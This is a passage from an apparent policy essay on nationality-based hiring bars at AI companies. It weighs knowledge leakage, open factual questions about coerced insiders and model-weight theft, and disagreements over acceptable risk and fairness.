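Measures that don't exclude people by nationality are weakest at protecting knowledge, as supporters of restrictions rightly argue. No company can stop a frightened researcher from describing a method over the phone. But a bar would have to cover everyone from the barred countries who knows something valuable, which could mean hundreds of people at a company with many foreign researchers. Some would take the same knowledge abroad, and most of it goes out of date within months or a year or two. A bar on existing staff would probably leak more knowledge than it protected. A bar on future hires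 for the few most valuable projects is harder to reject on security grounds, though it would still turn away many excellent researchers to prevent a rare event.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Many of the disagreements are about facts that someone could in principle discover.

| Question | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| How often do states threaten AI employees? | Confidential counts of reports, pooled across companies |
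| Do most victims hold the coercing state's passport? | The same counts, with family ties recorded separately by an outside researcher |
| Do access controls stop a coerced insider? | Tests in which an employee with normal access tries to take the weights |
| How many researchers would a bar drive away, and where to? | Tracking careers after any restriction, including the June order |
| Does a bar reduce reporting? | Anonymous staff surveys before and after |

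If tests showed that one coerced engineer could still copy the weights, the case for temporary restrictions would be much stronger. If most victims were citizens, a nationality bar would make little sense even to people who don't mind its unfairness. In November, CSET warned about the Nvidia affair that underreaction can expose technology, while overreaction can weaken the industry it is meant to protect. Without better data, nobody can say how close American policy is to either mistake.

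Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. With the 3% figure from earlier, barring 100 people for a year would exclude 97 whom no state would have coerced. Someone who thinks a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe may accept that ratio, and perhaps even 999 in 1,000, but someone who expects a competitor to match the model in three months won't.

People also disagree about whether it is acceptable to judge an individual by her government's behaviour. Some would reject a nationality bar even if it worked, since the researcher has done nothing wrong and can't change where her parents live. Others reply that security clearances already exclude people for reasons beyond their control, and that nobody has a right to hold the weights of a powerful model. That reply is fairly convincing for a few roles with custody of the weights, but much less so for a rule like the June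 order, which kept foreign staff from using the models their own company had built.
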